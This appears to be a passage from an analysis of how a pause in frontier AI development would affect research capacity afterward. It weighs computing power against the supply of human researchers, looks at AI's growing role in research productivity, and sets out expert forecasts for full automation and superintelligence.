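The data aren't good enough to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what a company used to train its models, based on one report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. On that estimate, research used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. The error would not matter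 much if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the answers from both models could be wrong.

The two models give different predictions for what happens after a pause. If chips can replace researchers, 64 times the computing power would easily make up for having 6,400 researchers instead of 10,000. If research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, researchers would be the bottleneck. Companies would have enough chips to run 64 times as many experiments at the pre-pause frontier, but too few researchers to design them and interpret the results. The surplus of chips would disappear once companies trained models 64 times as large, because each experiment would then need 64 times as much computing power.

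Spending suggests a middle position. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, a 1 per cent fall in researchers should reduce research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. Losing 36 per cent of researchers would then reduce it by about 14 per cent. If the rest of the budget went on computing, 25 per cent more chips would make up for that. Worldwide computing power has recently doubled every seven months, and at that rate the increase would take a little over two months.

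In normal times, computing power probably limits AI research more than the supply of researchers does. Many researchers seem to agree. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 11 of 16 interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automated AI research. But one interviewee called human time "a very key constraint" on progress today.

People matter more for new ideas that need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Proving that an idea works at frontier scale takes far more chips. If chips piled up during a pause, the supply of experienced people could well limit progress more than the supply of chips for the first year or so afterward,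 until companies had rebuilt their teams.

### When AI does part of the research

These estimates come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several signs of how quickly their role is growing:

- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
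- At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to running AI coding tools grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.
- When Anthropic compared its Claude Mythos Preview model with human researchers on research decisions, the model did better 64 per cent of the time. Its 2025 models had managed 50 per cent.

Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate. Faster coding also speeds up research less than it seems to, because experiments still take time and chips.

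To make up for the 3,600 researchers missing after three years, the remaining 6,400 would have to be 56 per cent more productive than before the pause. Any help they already got from AI when the pause began doesn't count towards this increase. During a pause on new models, the increase would have to come from using existing models better. Once the pause ended, stronger models could provide it quickly, perhaps before any new doctoral students had graduated.

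If AI could fully replace researchers, recovery would no longer depend on training people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a company could then expand its research by adding computing power, which is much faster. If effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) grows tenfold a year, the same money would pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

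AI does not yet raise research productivity enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI ability to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even with Anthropic's fourfold figure, they get an average of about 9 per cent since early 2025, though they think the effect is growing.

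Partial automation could even make some people more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, including some that only people can do. As AI speeds up the other tasks, the pace of research depends increasingly on the human ones. If those include choosing which experiments to run and which results to trust, losing many of the people with that judgement during a pause could set a company back more than losing many programmers.

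Existing models could also speed up retraining. A physicist joining an AI company after a pause, or a researcher returning after three years, could ask a model to explain unfamiliar code, suggest exercises and check their work. Models would probably help less with tacit knowledge about very large training runs.

The same models could reduce the demand for new researchers. If companies hired 250 a year instead of 500, and 5 per cent of the workforce still left each year, the workforce would eventually settle at 5,000 rather than 10,000, with or without a pause. That would not be a shortage if AI did the rest of the work, but a shortage could develop later because there would be fewer junior researchers to become senior ones.

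How much that matters depends on how soon AI can replace senior researchers too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If Kokotajlo is right and there is no pause, students starting a doctorate now will graduate too late to affect the outcome. A pause would delay superintelligence, so human researchers would matter for longer. If Erdil is right, companies that stop hiring junior researchers in 2027 could run short of experienced ones years before AI can do their jobs.
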